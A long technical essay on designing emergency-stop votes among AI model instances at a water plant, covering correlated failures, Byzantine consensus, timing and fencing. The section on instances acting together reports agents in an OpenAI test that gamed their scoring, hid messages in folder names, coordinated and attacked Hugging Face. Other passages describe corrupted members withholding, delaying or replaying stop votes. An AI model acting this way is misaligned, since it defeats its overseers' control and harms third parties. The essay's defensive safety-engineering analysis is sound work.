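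In deVadoss and Artzt's main illustration, a self-driving car has five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The four outvote the fifth, so the car continues. This avoids unnecessary braking if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the car hits them. Whether one vote should be enough to brake depends on how often a lone module is right and how much harm braking for a bag could do, which is greater on a busy motorway than in a car park.

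The formula treats all members as equally reliable. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* finds that whether counting votes is the best arrangement depends on the members' error probabilities. If the concentration sensors are much more reliable than the AI instances, giving every sensor and instance one vote in the same pool wastes information.

Sah's usual case also requires members to be more likely to vote for a stop when there is danger than when there is none. A model that withholds its vote in emergencies to keep running may not meet this requirement. If all the members behaved this way, Sah's analysis would leave only the two extreme rules, k = 0, which keeps the system permanently stopped, and k = n, which lets any member block a stop.

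## Allowing for faults that members share

The failure rates calculated so far assume that members fail independently, so that a 3-of-5 rule fails only if three separate faults coincide. In practice, one cause can disable several members together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. At the water plant, a power cut could stop all five instances, a frozen sensor could give all of them a normal reading, and a bad software update could make all of them miss the same danger. Five members give no more protection than one against this kind of fault.

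### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for shared faults with a single number, the *beta factor*, which is the fraction of a device's failures that disable every device in the group. Call it b. If a device develops hidden faults at a rate λ, it develops shared faults at a rate bλ and faults of its own at a rate (1 − b)λ. A shared fault defeats any k-of-n rule, so for these faults the whole group behaves like a single device. With a time T between tests, the average probability of failure on demand for a 1-of-2 pair is about

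((1 − b)λT)²/3 + bλT/2.

The first term comes from the formula for two independent devices, and the second from the formula for one device.

In Kenexis's example, a single device has a probability of failure on demand of 0.033, and a 1-of-2 pair has 0.0014 if its faults are independent. If 5% of faults are shared (a beta factor of 5%), those faults alone contribute 0.05 × 0.033, or about 0.0017, which is more than 0.0014. The total is 0.0029, about double the probability with independent faults.

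| Stop rule | All faults independent | 5% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.00007 | 0.0017 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0043 | 0.0055 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0007 | 0.0023 |

With 5% shared faults, adding a third device to the 1-of-2 pair and still requiring only one vote cuts the probability of failure on demand by less than half. If all faults were independent, it would make failure 20 times less likely. Further devices hardly reduce the probability. Lowering the beta factor from 5% to 1% would improve the pair about as much as the third device does, without giving the plant another device to maintain.

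The beta factor is a rough tool. It assumes that a shared cause disables every device, although a real one may disable only two out of three. The result also depends heavily on the factor's value, which engineers usually have to estimate because common-cause failures are rare.

### Two breakers at the Salem reactor

The first reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a 1-of-2 arrangement. The power that held up its control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the reaction.

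On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. Operators stopped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's analysis of the incident, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Both breakers failed again on 25 February, and this time operators stopped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds.

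The manual stop worked because each breaker had two release mechanisms. An undervoltage attachment opened the breaker when its coil lost power, and a shunt trip opened it when a different coil received power. The automatic signal operated only the undervoltage attachment, whose latch had jammed on both breakers. The manual switch operated both mechanisms, and the shunt trip opened the breakers. The automatic signal cut the power, which is the usual advice for stopping a system, but this could not free a jammed latch.

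Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, attributes the failures mainly to excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and improper maintenance. The plant had had no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since installing them. In January 1983, after a breaker at Salem's second reactor had failed to open, technicians cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on the first reactor's breakers but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Both breakers opened correctly on 20 February but failed two days later. A third breaker of the same type, with the same maintenance, might well have failed too.

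The plant also restarted the reactor without knowing that its automatic shutdown had failed. The operators had acted so quickly on 22 February that the investigation concentrated on why they had stopped the reactor by hand. Dircks recounts that staff recognised the first failure only on 26 February, when they re-examined a computer printout of the sequence of events. When a backup works, staff may not notice that the equipment it backs up has failed, so the water plant's records should show which route closed the valve and which routes should have closed it but did not.

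The NRC model shows how far the two breakers were from independent. It puts the normal probability that one half of the automatic system fails at 0.0015, and the probability that the other half then fails too at 0.19. Their product gives a total failure about once in 3,500 demands. If the two halves failed independently, a total failure would occur about once in 440,000 demands (0.0015 squared). The 0.19 works much like a beta factor, and it is nearly four times the 5% in the earlier example.

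According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the regulator required the automatic signal to operate the shunt trip as well in reactors of two makes, including Salem's. It also required every plant to test its different release mechanisms separately, but it did not ask for more breakers. At the water plant, the equivalent of the shunt trip would be an operator's button that cuts the valve's air supply directly, because a button that sent its command through the instances' network and the controller's software would share their faults.

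### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Every copy of a program contains the same bugs. One remedy, *N-version programming*, is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification and let the programs vote. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the researchers ran all of them on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the researchers had not applied the method rigorously enough. Knight and Leveson replied that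 they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had not claimed that the method was useless.

Separately written programs may well be more reliable together than one program alone, and stricter methods may make their mistakes more varied. But a designer cannot multiply the programs' failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

Members can fail together even if they share no code, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose each of the five instances misses 5% of ordinary emergencies and 55% of unusual ones, and one emergency in ten is unusual. Each instance then misses 10% overall, the same rate as in the earlier calculations. Even if the instances err independently within each type of emergency, a 3-of-5 rule fails in 6% of emergencies. That is about seven times the 0.9% calculated for instances that are equally likely to miss any emergency.

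Language models appear to have similar problems. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a theoretical paper on votes among AI agents, summarises several measurements. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models for a truthful answer could be no better than using a single answer, and could amplify misconceptions that the models shared. Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors limit the gain from a majority vote. In a study of model-written code, errors clustered, although mixing different models helped. He and Yu don't claim that this holds for every group of models, and none of these studies tested how models respond to an industrial emergency.

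Buying each instance from a different company may help, but it does not guarantee that their faults are independent. Models from different providers may share training data, software libraries and training methods, as He and Yu point out. Shared inputs can matter even more than differences between the models. Five models from five companies would all miss an overdose if they relied on the same frozen sensor.

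### Allowing for honest mistakes

He and Yu propose a voting rule that accounts for shared errors. In their model, AI agents vote on proposed changes to a computer system, such as giving an account permission to alter data. A change goes ahead when k of the n agents sign an approval. An agent counts as honest if it follows the voting procedure, even when its judgement is wrong. Honest agents can therefore approve a harmful change, with every signature valid and no sign of an attack.

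Their conditions use three allowances:

- f is the number of corrupted members, as before.
- e is the number of honest members that may wrongly endorse the same bad proposal.
- u is the number of honest members that may give no usable support to a good proposal, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or answer in a form that does not match the others.

The values e and u are upper limits, not averages. The group should exceed each limit only with a small probability that the designer chooses, such as 5%. The designer estimates them by giving the whole group test cases with known answers and counting how many members go wrong on the same case.

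Testing members one at a time would miss shared errors, and comparing them in pairs can miss them too. Suppose three instances each miss half of all emergencies. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same emergency one time in eight. If instead either exactly one instance or all three miss each emergency, with the four possible combinations equally likely, each instance still misses half and any two still look independent, but all three miss the same emergency one time in four.

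| Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|
| A bad proposal cannot pass | k > f + e |
| Two conflicting proposals cannot both pass | 2k − n > f |
| A good proposal can pass | k ≤ n − f − u |

The conditions for bad and good proposals are the earlier limits on k, with separate allowances for the two kinds of honest mistake. The condition on conflicting proposals uses the overlap argument behind the 3f + 1 rule, which is that any two groups of k members share at least 2k − n members. This condition does not include e and u because honest members may judge wrongly but do not sign two conflicting decisions.

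Copies of a single model are the worst case. He and Yu prove that if a hidden weakness makes every copy endorse the same bad proposal, and there are at least k copies, the probability of a wrong decision is at least the probability that the weakness takes effect, no matter how many more copies are added.

The same reasoning applies to missed emergencies. Suppose each instance misses 10% of emergencies, and half of those misses come from a weakness that all the instances share. They then all miss the same 5%, so the plant fails to stop in at least 5% of emergencies, whether it has five instances or fifty, and even if a single vote is enough to stop it. If the misses were independent, a 1-of-5 rule would fail in only 0.001% of emergencies.

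He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven agents, one of them corrupted. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. The threshold must then be above six votes to block bad proposals, but good proposals are guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. For a mixed group, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a threshold of five satisfies all the conditions. The paper reports no experiments, so the example shows how the method works but is not evidence that mixing models lowers e and u by that much.

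The measurements also go out of date. He and Yu suggest they should normally expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model changes. They also warn that an attacker who knows the test cases can choose a situation the tests did not cover. This is a serious limitation for an emergency stop, because the most dangerous emergencies may be the ones nobody thought to test.

Their paper also proves that a group cannot show that its decision is correct by votes alone. It needs something more, such as a trusted check, independent evidence or a known limit on how often its members are wrong together. At the water plant, a concentration sensor that the instances do not use could supply independent evidence.

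### Why a one-way stop needs fewer members

He and Yu's conditions cover approvals in general, but a one-way stop needs only two of those conditions. The following is derived from their conditions and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose the only proposal is "stop now", which is bad when nothing is wrong and good in an emergency. Then e is the number of honest members that may raise the same false alarm, and u is the number that may miss the danger or vote too late. Preventing a needless stop requires k > f + e, and guaranteeing a stop in an emergency requires k ≤ n − f − u.

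The condition on conflicting proposals is no longer necessary, because a one-way stop has no opposite decision for members to approve. Both remaining conditions can hold if

n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1.

Suppose f, e and u are all 1. The stop then needs k ≥ 3 and k ≤ n − 2, so five members with k = 3 are enough, as in the earlier calculation. Full agreement also requires 2k − n > 1. Five members with k = 3 give only 1, but six members with k = 4 give 2, so full agreement takes six members and four votes.

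| Corrupted (f) | False alarms (e) | Misses (u) | One-way stop | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 members, k = 2 | 4 members, k = 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 members, k = 3 | 6 members, k = 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 members, k = 3 | 8 members, k = 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 members, k = 4 | 9 members, k = 6 |

The top row shows the familiar 2f + 1 and 3f + 1. In the row with two misses, the stop keeps the low threshold of three, while full agreement needs two more members and two more votes. Missed dangers therefore increase the number of extra members and votes needed to run the stop through the same protocol as the dose.

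A cautious designer could instead treat every mistaken member as corrupted, an approach that He and Yu call deliberately pessimistic. It requires 3(f + e) + 1 members, or seven when f and e are both 1, and it still does not account for members that miss the danger.

Dropping the agreement condition does not solve the problem for a group of clones. With the invented figures for seven copies, the threshold k would still have to be more than six to rule out needless stops but at most four to guarantee a stop when one is needed. The designer could set k at four and accept the risk of needless stops, but the plant would then be safe only if no more than two honest copies missed the danger. A lower threshold would allow for more misses, but copies of one model may all miss the danger, and then even k = 1 does not help.

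### Instances that act together

In these conditions, f is a fixed number. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that f = 1 may be too optimistic for the five dosing instances, even though an attacker who corrupts E has not necessarily reached A to D.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs began to look for ways to cheat.

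Some of the agents noticed that others were downloading software from the same internal server. The server let them create folders, so they wrote messages to one another in the folder names. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to METR, they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring worked.

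About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then quickly rose to over 90%. Early on, a single agent organised much of the cheating. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one model.

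The incident does not show how often separate instances would conspire to block a stop. The 90% refers only to agents that were already using the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and none of them was voting on an emergency. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their behaviour. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material and says that they made mistakes. Even if the counts are inexact, instances that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and hundreds of them acted together, which is the finding that matters for a stop rule.

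At the water plant, a corrupted E could try to recruit the others through anything all five can read and write, such as a maintenance log, a shared database or a software server. Removing these channels makes coordination harder, but designers may overlook some of them. The designers at OpenAI had not intended their software server to carry messages. Copies of one model may also make the same bad decision without communicating, because they respond to the same situation in the same way.

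A safer choice is to set f to the size of the largest group that might fail or act together. The next table shows this choice for five instances. It assumes that only instances of the same model fail or act together, that one model fails at a time, and that the other instances all judge the situation correctly.

| Models in use | f | To stop in an emergency | To prevent a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
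| Five models, one instance each | 1 | k ≤ 4 | k ≥ 2 |
| Three models, with 2, 2 and 1 instances | 2 | k ≤ 3 | k ≥ 3 |
| Two models, with 3 and 2 instances | 3 | k ≤ 2 | k ≥ 4 |
| One model, five instances | 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

With two models, no threshold meets both conditions. A designer who puts safety first would choose k = 2, so that the two instances in the smaller group can close the valve without the other three. Those three could then also close it needlessly, but the operators would notice.

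A vote among instances of a single model cannot guarantee a stop, so the plant has to rely on the concentration sensors and the operator's button, each with its own route to the valve. If those routes share a power supply, a cable or a maintenance mistake, they can fail together too, as the two breakers at Salem did.

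## Getting stop votes through in time

Even with enough independent members, a stop rule can fail if their votes arrive too late or reach only some of the devices that have to stop. Networks delay and lose messages, and a corrupted member can control when it sends its vote and to whom.

### Slow members and dead members

Suppose instance A has heard from B, C and D but not from E. E may have crashed, its answer may still be on the way, or it may be withholding the answer. If a message can take any length of time, A cannot find out which by waiting, because the answer could arrive just after A gives up. *Proximal Byzantine Agreement*, by Shadmon and Arden, makes the same point that faulty members withholding their values look just like honest members cut off by a network fault.

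Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can guarantee that members ever decide between two values, such as "stop" and "carry on", if messages can take any length of time to arrive and the members cannot use time-outs. This holds even if every message eventually arrives, at most one member crashes, and none of them lies.

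The proof has two steps, and the first shows that at least one starting position has no fixed outcome. The starting positions can be arranged in a row, from one where no instance wants to stop to one where all five do, with one more instance wanting to stop each time. The first position leads to "carry on" and the last leads to "stop". If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbours somewhere in the row would lead to opposite decisions, although they differ in only one instance's wish. But if that instance crashes before it sends anything, the other four cannot tell the two positions apart and must decide the same way in both, so the two outcomes cannot both be fixed.

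Fischer and his co-authors then show that as long as the outcome is open, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves the outcome open. By repeating this, the network can postpone the decision forever. No member crashes in this sequence. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this delay, because it means the members cannot safely wait to hear from everyone.

In a network without time limits, every commit protocol that databases use has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow or unreachable member can make all the others wait indefinitely. Improving two-phase commit can move this window but not remove it.

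The theorem does not rule out a reliable shutdown, because its model excludes clocks and deadlines, and a plant can use both. The theorem also covers only protocols that must always end in one of two final decisions, but in a one-way stop the only final decision is to stop. The plant runs until there are k stop votes. If k honest members vote to stop and their messages arrive, every honest member stops.

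Fischer and colleagues say their result does not rule out solutions in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that only have to decide with probability 1. Bracha's *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987) uses the second approach. That approach suits a database better than a dosing valve because it sets no deadline for a decision.

An emergency stop therefore must not wait for every answer. Up to f members may never reply, so the others can count on at most n − f answers, and the system needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if too few arrive by then. At the water plant, the first stop vote could start a timer in every instance that receives it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three stop votes stop the plant at once. If the timer runs out first, an instance carries on only if it holds signed approvals from three members, the same number as under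 run permission. Missing answers then count towards stopping, but one false alarm cannot stop the plant if three other members approve in time.

A member that misses the deadline should stay on the list of voters. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, warn that an attacker can delay honest members until the group excludes them as faulty, and that delaying members is generally easier than taking control of them. If the plant excluded A and B this way but still required three votes, E would have a veto again.

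### Forwarding the votes before stopping

If a single valve controller counts all the votes, the instances do not have to agree with one another. Shadmon and Arden observe that industrial control systems often work this way. Suppose instead that the plant adds the chemical at five points and each instance operates the valve at one of them. All five valves have to close, and the votes travel over a shared network.

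The following procedure needs no leader:

1. An instance that detects the danger signs a stop vote and sends it to all the others.
2. An instance that receives a valid vote for the first time passes it on to all the others.
3. An instance that holds valid votes from three different members combines them into a stop certificate, sends it to everyone, and only then closes its valve.
4. An instance that receives a certificate checks the signatures, forwards the certificate and closes its valve.

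The order of actions in step 3 matters when E casts the deciding vote. In the next table, A and B detect an overdose, C and D miss it, and E tries to stop only half the group.

| Event | Members stop first | Members forward first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B vote to stop | A to D each hold two votes | A to D each hold two votes |
| E sends a stop vote to A and B only | A and B hold three votes, C and D hold two | A and B hold three votes, C and D hold two |
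| A and B act | They close their valves and shut down | They send the certificate to everyone, then close their valves |
| C and D act | **They keep dosing** | **They forward the certificate and close their valves** |

E can still decide whether this stop happens, because A and B have only two votes without it, but it can no longer choose which honest members stop. If messages between honest members take at most time d, all honest members have the certificate within d of the first one sending it. If A crashes after reaching only C, C still sends the certificate to B and D.

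E may refuse to close its own valve. If the valve controllers can check signatures themselves, A can send the certificate directly to the controller for E's valve, which closes the valve without E's help.

On an unreliable network, members have to send each message more than once. If the network loses half of all messages at random, eight attempts all fail only 0.4% of the time. *PISTIS* (Kozhaya, Decouchant and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for industrial control that uses this kind of repetition. Members keep resending signed messages and adding their signatures, and a member accepts a message once it has more than 2f signatures. In simulations with 49 members, the protocol withstood the loss of up to half of all messages.

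PISTIS is close to the procedure above, but its members accept a message before spreading the proof. This works for a sensor reading, because a member can still send messages after accepting the reading. An instance that acts on a stop order might not be able to, if it shuts itself down. It is therefore better for the instance to forward the certificate first, and to keep running after its valve closes so that it can send it again.

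### Reliable broadcast

Bracha found a way to prevent partial delivery without signatures. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets out his *reliable broadcast* in four steps:

1. A leader sends a message to all members.
2. Each member repeats the first version it receives to everyone, as an "echo".
3. A member votes for a version once it has received matching echoes from n − f members, or votes from f + 1 members.
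4. A member accepts the version once n − f members have voted for it.

With five members, one of them corrupted, a member votes for a version after receiving four echoes of it or two votes for it, and accepts it after receiving four votes. The four-echo requirement prevents a lying leader from getting two versions accepted, because any two groups of four share at least three members, at least two of them honest, and an honest member echoes only one version.

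Letting a member vote once it has received two votes from others ensures that every honest member finishes. If C accepts a message after four votes, at least three came from honest members, who sent them to everybody. Every other honest member therefore receives at least two votes and adds its own, so all of them eventually have four. Voting after two votes is safe because at least one of the two came from an honest member.

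Forwarding a certificate achieves the same result as reliable broadcast, with less work. Anyone can check the three signatures, so one message is enough for a member that has received nothing else. Reliable broadcast needs an extra exchange of votes and requires 3f + 1 members, compared with 2f + 1 for a signed one-way stop. Reliable broadcast may still suit simple devices that cannot handle signatures but can identify which wire a message came from.

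A corrupted leader can also send nothing, and then no instance accepts anything. If a plant used reliable broadcast for stopping, every instance would therefore need to lead the broadcast of its own stop vote.

### Leaders that delay a decision

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, depends more on its leader. The leader assigns a number to each request, and the other members confirm this order in two rounds of messages before they carry the request out. A member starts a timer when it receives a request and calls for a new leader if the timer runs out before the request is complete.

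In Castro and Liskov's design, members take over as leader in turn, so at most f corrupted leaders can serve in a row. The waiting time doubles if a new leader also fails. With five members, one of them corrupted, a silent leader delays the request by one time-out. With ten members and three corrupted leaders in a row, timers that start at 10 seconds would delay the request by 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 seconds before an honest leader took over.

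A corrupted leader can cause more delay by working slowly than by falling silent. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011) point out in *Prime* that PBFT members time only the first request in their queue and restart the timer when they complete it. A leader can therefore keep its position by handling one request just before each time-out. If the time-out is 10 seconds, a stop request queued behind two dose changes can take almost 30 seconds without giving any member grounds to replace the leader.

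An attacker can also make the time-out longer. In Amir and colleagues' example, the attacker disrupts the network to trigger several changes of leader, each of which doubles the time-out. The attacker stops disrupting the network when a corrupted member becomes leader. PBFT cannot shorten the time-out again, so this leader can delay every request by far more than the original limit.

Amir and colleagues had seen such a slowdown in their own system, Steward. In a 2005 test by the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers slowed Steward to 20% of its potential speed, although it still met its safety and liveness requirements. Amir's team later found they could slow it to about 1%.

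The Prime protocol satisfies a stricter requirement than liveness, called "bounded delay". Once the network is stable enough, the time between an honest member receiving a request and the honest members carrying it out must have an upper limit. This is better for a plant than liveness, but it is still not sufficient, because the definition does not fix the size of the limit and the limit applies only after the network has stabilized. The leaderless procedure avoids the problem because a slow member can delay only its own vote.

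### Forged votes and old votes

Signatures prevent E from forging a vote from A as long as E cannot obtain A's signing key, so the instances should not keep their keys on a shared disk.

PBFT protects most messages with message authentication codes, which are faster than signatures and use a secret key shared by two members. If A sends B a message with such a code, B can tell that it came from A but can't prove this to C, because B has the same key and could have written the message itself. A certificate that members pass on therefore needs signatures. Castro and Liskov cite another publication's figure of 43 milliseconds for a signature on a 1990s computer, which was slow for a busy file server but would hardly matter for five stop votes.

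A valid signature on a stop vote doesn't show that the vote is current. Suppose A and B vote to stop during an incident in March, and E keeps copies of their votes. In June, E adds its own vote and presents a certificate with three valid signatures. James Madison University's chapter describes the underlying difficulty in a network without time limits, where a general who receives an order cannot tell whether it belongs to the present battle or to one from years ago.

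The remedy is to number the plant's operating periods. The operators raise the number at each restart, every vote includes it, and members count only votes with the current number. A vote should also state its purpose. PISTIS labels its two kinds of signed message differently so that an attacker cannot pass one off as the other. The plant could likewise label votes so that E cannot reuse those from a drill.

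Numbering can itself cause the system to miss a real emergency. If C was offline during the restart and still uses the old number, the others will discard its stop vote. Kozhaya and colleagues warn that corrupted members can exploit this unless a returning member learns the latest numbers. Each instance should therefore have to confirm the current number before its own valve can reopen.

Labelling votes with times would be riskier than numbering them. If C's clock is an hour slow, the others could reject its vote as old. With numbered votes, clock errors affect only the deadlines, not whether a certificate is valid.

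### When the network splits

A network fault can split the instances into groups that cannot reach each other. Suppose A and B are on one side, and C, D and the corrupted E are on the other. A, B, C and D detect the overdose and vote to stop, but E does not. Each side has two stop votes and needs three, so the valves stay open although four of the five instances have voted to close them.

The deadline resolves this. When the timers run out, neither side has three approvals, so the honest members on both sides close their valves.

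A side that has lost its quorum should stop even if its own members see no danger. Suppose A and B both consider the water safe but cannot reach anyone else. They have two approvals, and the three missing members may all have voted to stop. In general, if an instance has n − k or fewer approvals, at least k members have not approved, and all of them may want to stop. A and B can also no longer make an emergency stop by vote, because that takes three votes and they have only two.

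PISTIS has a similar rule that applies even when no vote is under way. Its members regularly send out signed "heartbeat" messages for others to sign. A member becomes "passive" if it does not collect 2f + 1 signatures on its heartbeat in time, counting its own. It then no longer starts or accepts broadcasts, but it still relays messages for the others. If the protocol can no longer meet its time limits, it triggers a fail-safe shutdown of the whole system.

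A corrupted member that can reach both sides can still sign an approval for one and a stop vote for the other. To rule out a stop certificate elsewhere despite this, an instance needs n − k + 1 + f approvals, or four out of five at the water plant. Requiring this many would cause more needless stops, because one stop vote and one silent member would be enough to close the valves.

E can also send its approval to A and B so late that no forwarded copy reaches C and D before their deadline. C and D might then stop while A and B carry on. If a partial stop would be dangerous, a physical link that closes the valves together is probably better than another round of messages.

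### A time budget

The deadline has to be short enough to prevent harm and long enough for honest members to answer. In the earlier example, an overdose becomes harmful after 60 seconds, detection takes 20 seconds and the valve takes 5 seconds to close. Suppose a message takes at most half a second to arrive and members send each message eight times, half a second apart. The last copy then arrives within 4 seconds. These figures are assumptions, and a real plant would have to measure its own.

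| Step | Longest time | Left out of 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| An instance detects the overdose | 20 s | 40 s |
| Its stop vote reaches the others | 4 s | 36 s |
| The certificate reaches the others | 4 s | 32 s |
| The valves close | 5 s | 27 s |

The members can wait at most the remaining 27 seconds for missing votes. If a clock may run 1% slow, the timer setting must be no more than 27 × 0.99, or about 26.7 seconds.

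The timer also has a lower limit. The instance that votes first has to allow 4 seconds for its vote to arrive, time for the others to check their sensors, and 4 seconds for their answers to come back. If a model takes up to 6 seconds to respond, the total is 14 seconds. A 15-second timer would meet both limits. On the slow clock it would last 15.2 seconds, so the valves would close after 48.2 seconds at the latest, with almost 12 seconds to spare.

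If the overdose became harmful after 45 seconds, only 12 seconds would remain for waiting, which is less than the 14 seconds that honest members may need. No timer setting would then both protect the water and give honest members enough time. A 12-second timer would stop the plant needlessly whenever they took longer than that to answer. The designer would do better to speed up the detection or the valve.

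The network is often the easiest part to speed up. PISTIS guarantees delivery within 24 times the longest message delay, if it uses the round length its designers recommend. That would be 12 seconds if the longest delay is half a second, but about a quarter of a second if it is 10 milliseconds. On a fast local network, sensing, waiting for the models to respond and moving the valve would take up most of the time available.

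A leader could also delay a stop request beyond the time budget. The request that waited behind two dose changes took almost 30 seconds, which is more than the 27 seconds available.

### AI modules under Byzantine consensus

In their 2025 proposal, deVadoss and Artzt recommend PBFT or one of its successors for groups of AI modules. They expect the protocol to guarantee that no two healthy modules settle on different outputs, and that the modules eventually reach a decision as long as a majority of them are functioning.

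The first guarantee is valuable because it would prevent E from giving two instances different versions of a decision. The decision could still be wrong, and deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that modules with a shared bias could agree on a bad one.

The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's figures require 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 modules for a decision. With seven modules and f = 2, a decision takes five, so four healthy modules can't reach one on their own even though they are a majority.

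PBFT's members agree on the order in which to carry out requests, and Castro and Liskov require them to be deterministic so that they all produce the same result. The AI modules would have to judge whether a request is wise, which PBFT's members do not do, and healthy modules can disagree. If two modules in a car vote to brake, two vote to swerve and one votes to carry on, no option has a quorum. Replacing the leader would not help, because the leader did not cause the disagreement.

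Without a quorum, no new command takes effect. This would keep an assistant from sending a harmful answer, but at the water plant the chemical would keep flowing at the last dose until the modules reached a quorum.

Besides replacing the leader, deVadoss and Artzt mention handing control to a human or a safe mode when no agreement is possible. An emergency stop depends on this fallback, but they leave it to future work. A plant could still use their design to set the dose if the valve controller closed the valve whenever the modules failed to agree by a deadline, and if three signed stop votes could close it at any time without going through the leader.

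## Stopping a member that does not comply

Even if a stop vote arrives in time, it has no effect on a member that ignores it. If E keeps ordering the dosing valve open after the others have voted to close it, something other than E has to close the valve. The path that carries out a stop must therefore work without the software, power supply, network connection or approval of the member it is meant to stop.

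### Fencing in server clusters

Engineers who run server clusters, groups of computers that take over one another's work, face this problem whenever a machine stops responding. If two servers can write to the same disk and one stops responding, the other should take over its database. But Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* points out that an unresponsive machine may still be using the data. If both write to the disk, they can corrupt the data on it.

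A member that does not comply can be stopped by *fencing*, which means cutting off its power, network or storage from outside, without its cooperation. The surviving server signals a device, such as a remote-controlled power switch, to cut off the suspect server, and takes over only after the device confirms the cutoff.

The manual for Pacemaker, open-source software that manages such clusters, defines when a fencing device is independent. The device must not rely on its target working properly, so logging in to the faulty server and telling it to shut down is acceptable only in tests. It must not use the cluster's own network, because a failure of that network is a common reason for fencing. At least one device per server must also have a power supply separate from the server's. From outside, a server without power looks the same as one without a network connection, and the cluster cannot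 use a device that lost power with the server to tell which has happened.

A confirmation of shutdown can also be wrong. The driver for one common type of power controller might report success before the server is off, according to the driver's own warning, which is reproduced in Pacemaker's manual. At the water plant, a current meter on E's power outlet would be better evidence that E is off than a message from the switch.

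Clusters often reboot a fenced server, which is appropriate after a crash. But a corrupted instance could restart with the same instructions, so the plant should switch it off and leave it off.

### When the fencing device fails

Some servers have a built-in controller that can switch them off but shares their power supply. If both lose power, the controller cannot confirm that the server is off. According to SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head", another name for fencing), the cluster then keeps trying to fence the server indefinitely, and all its other operations on services wait. The data are safe, but the database may stay offline until somebody intervenes.

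A second fencing device reduces this risk. Pacemaker lets engineers arrange devices in levels, for example the built-in controller first and external power switches second. If any device in a level fails, Pacemaker tries the next level. For critical work, SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) recommends two or three devices.

Waiting for confirmation protects a database, but at the water plant it would be dangerous while the valve is open. Pacemaker allows 60 seconds for a fencing operation by default and generally adds a fifth for its own processing, so a failed attempt can take 72 seconds before a second device starts. In the running example, an overdose becomes harmful after 60 seconds. The valve therefore has to close first, whether or not anyone has switched E off. Dosing should not resume without proof that E is off.

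### When two machines fence each other

If two servers lose contact, each may treat the other as failed and order its power cut. Red Hat's *Fencing delays* warns that this can leave both down. According to SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)*, the data survive but the cluster loses all its services.

The usual remedy is to make each server wait for a random time before it fences the other. Suppose both delays are equally likely to take any value up to D seconds, and a power cut takes c seconds to work. Both servers go down if their delays differ by less than c, which has probability

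1 − (1 − c/D)².

If a cut takes one second, a random delay of up to 8 seconds, as in Pacemaker's example, leaves a 23% chance that both members go down. With a delay of up to 20 seconds, as in SUSE's example, the chance is about 10%.

A fixed delay on one side is more reliable. In Alteeve's *The 2-Node Myth*, the backup server waits 15 seconds before fencing the main one, so the main server wins as long as its own fencing command takes effect within that time. But Alteeve's *Fence Loop* describes how the servers can then fence each other again after every restart when the connection is still broken, the cluster software starts automatically and the servers do not need a quorum.

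Fencing delays determine which server survives, but they don't ensure that it is the right one. SUSE states that a cluster without a quorum cannot determine the right server to fence. In larger clusters, generally only the side with a quorum may fence the other, so Red Hat sees little benefit in delays there.

Pacemaker normally lets any server operate any fencing device, on the assumption that the servers are honest. If the water plant did the same, a corrupted E could switch off A to D, so the operators should control the power switches. If the instances must be able to fence one another when nobody is on site, the switch controller should check for three signed votes against the target before switching it off.

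### Layers of enforcement for AI agents

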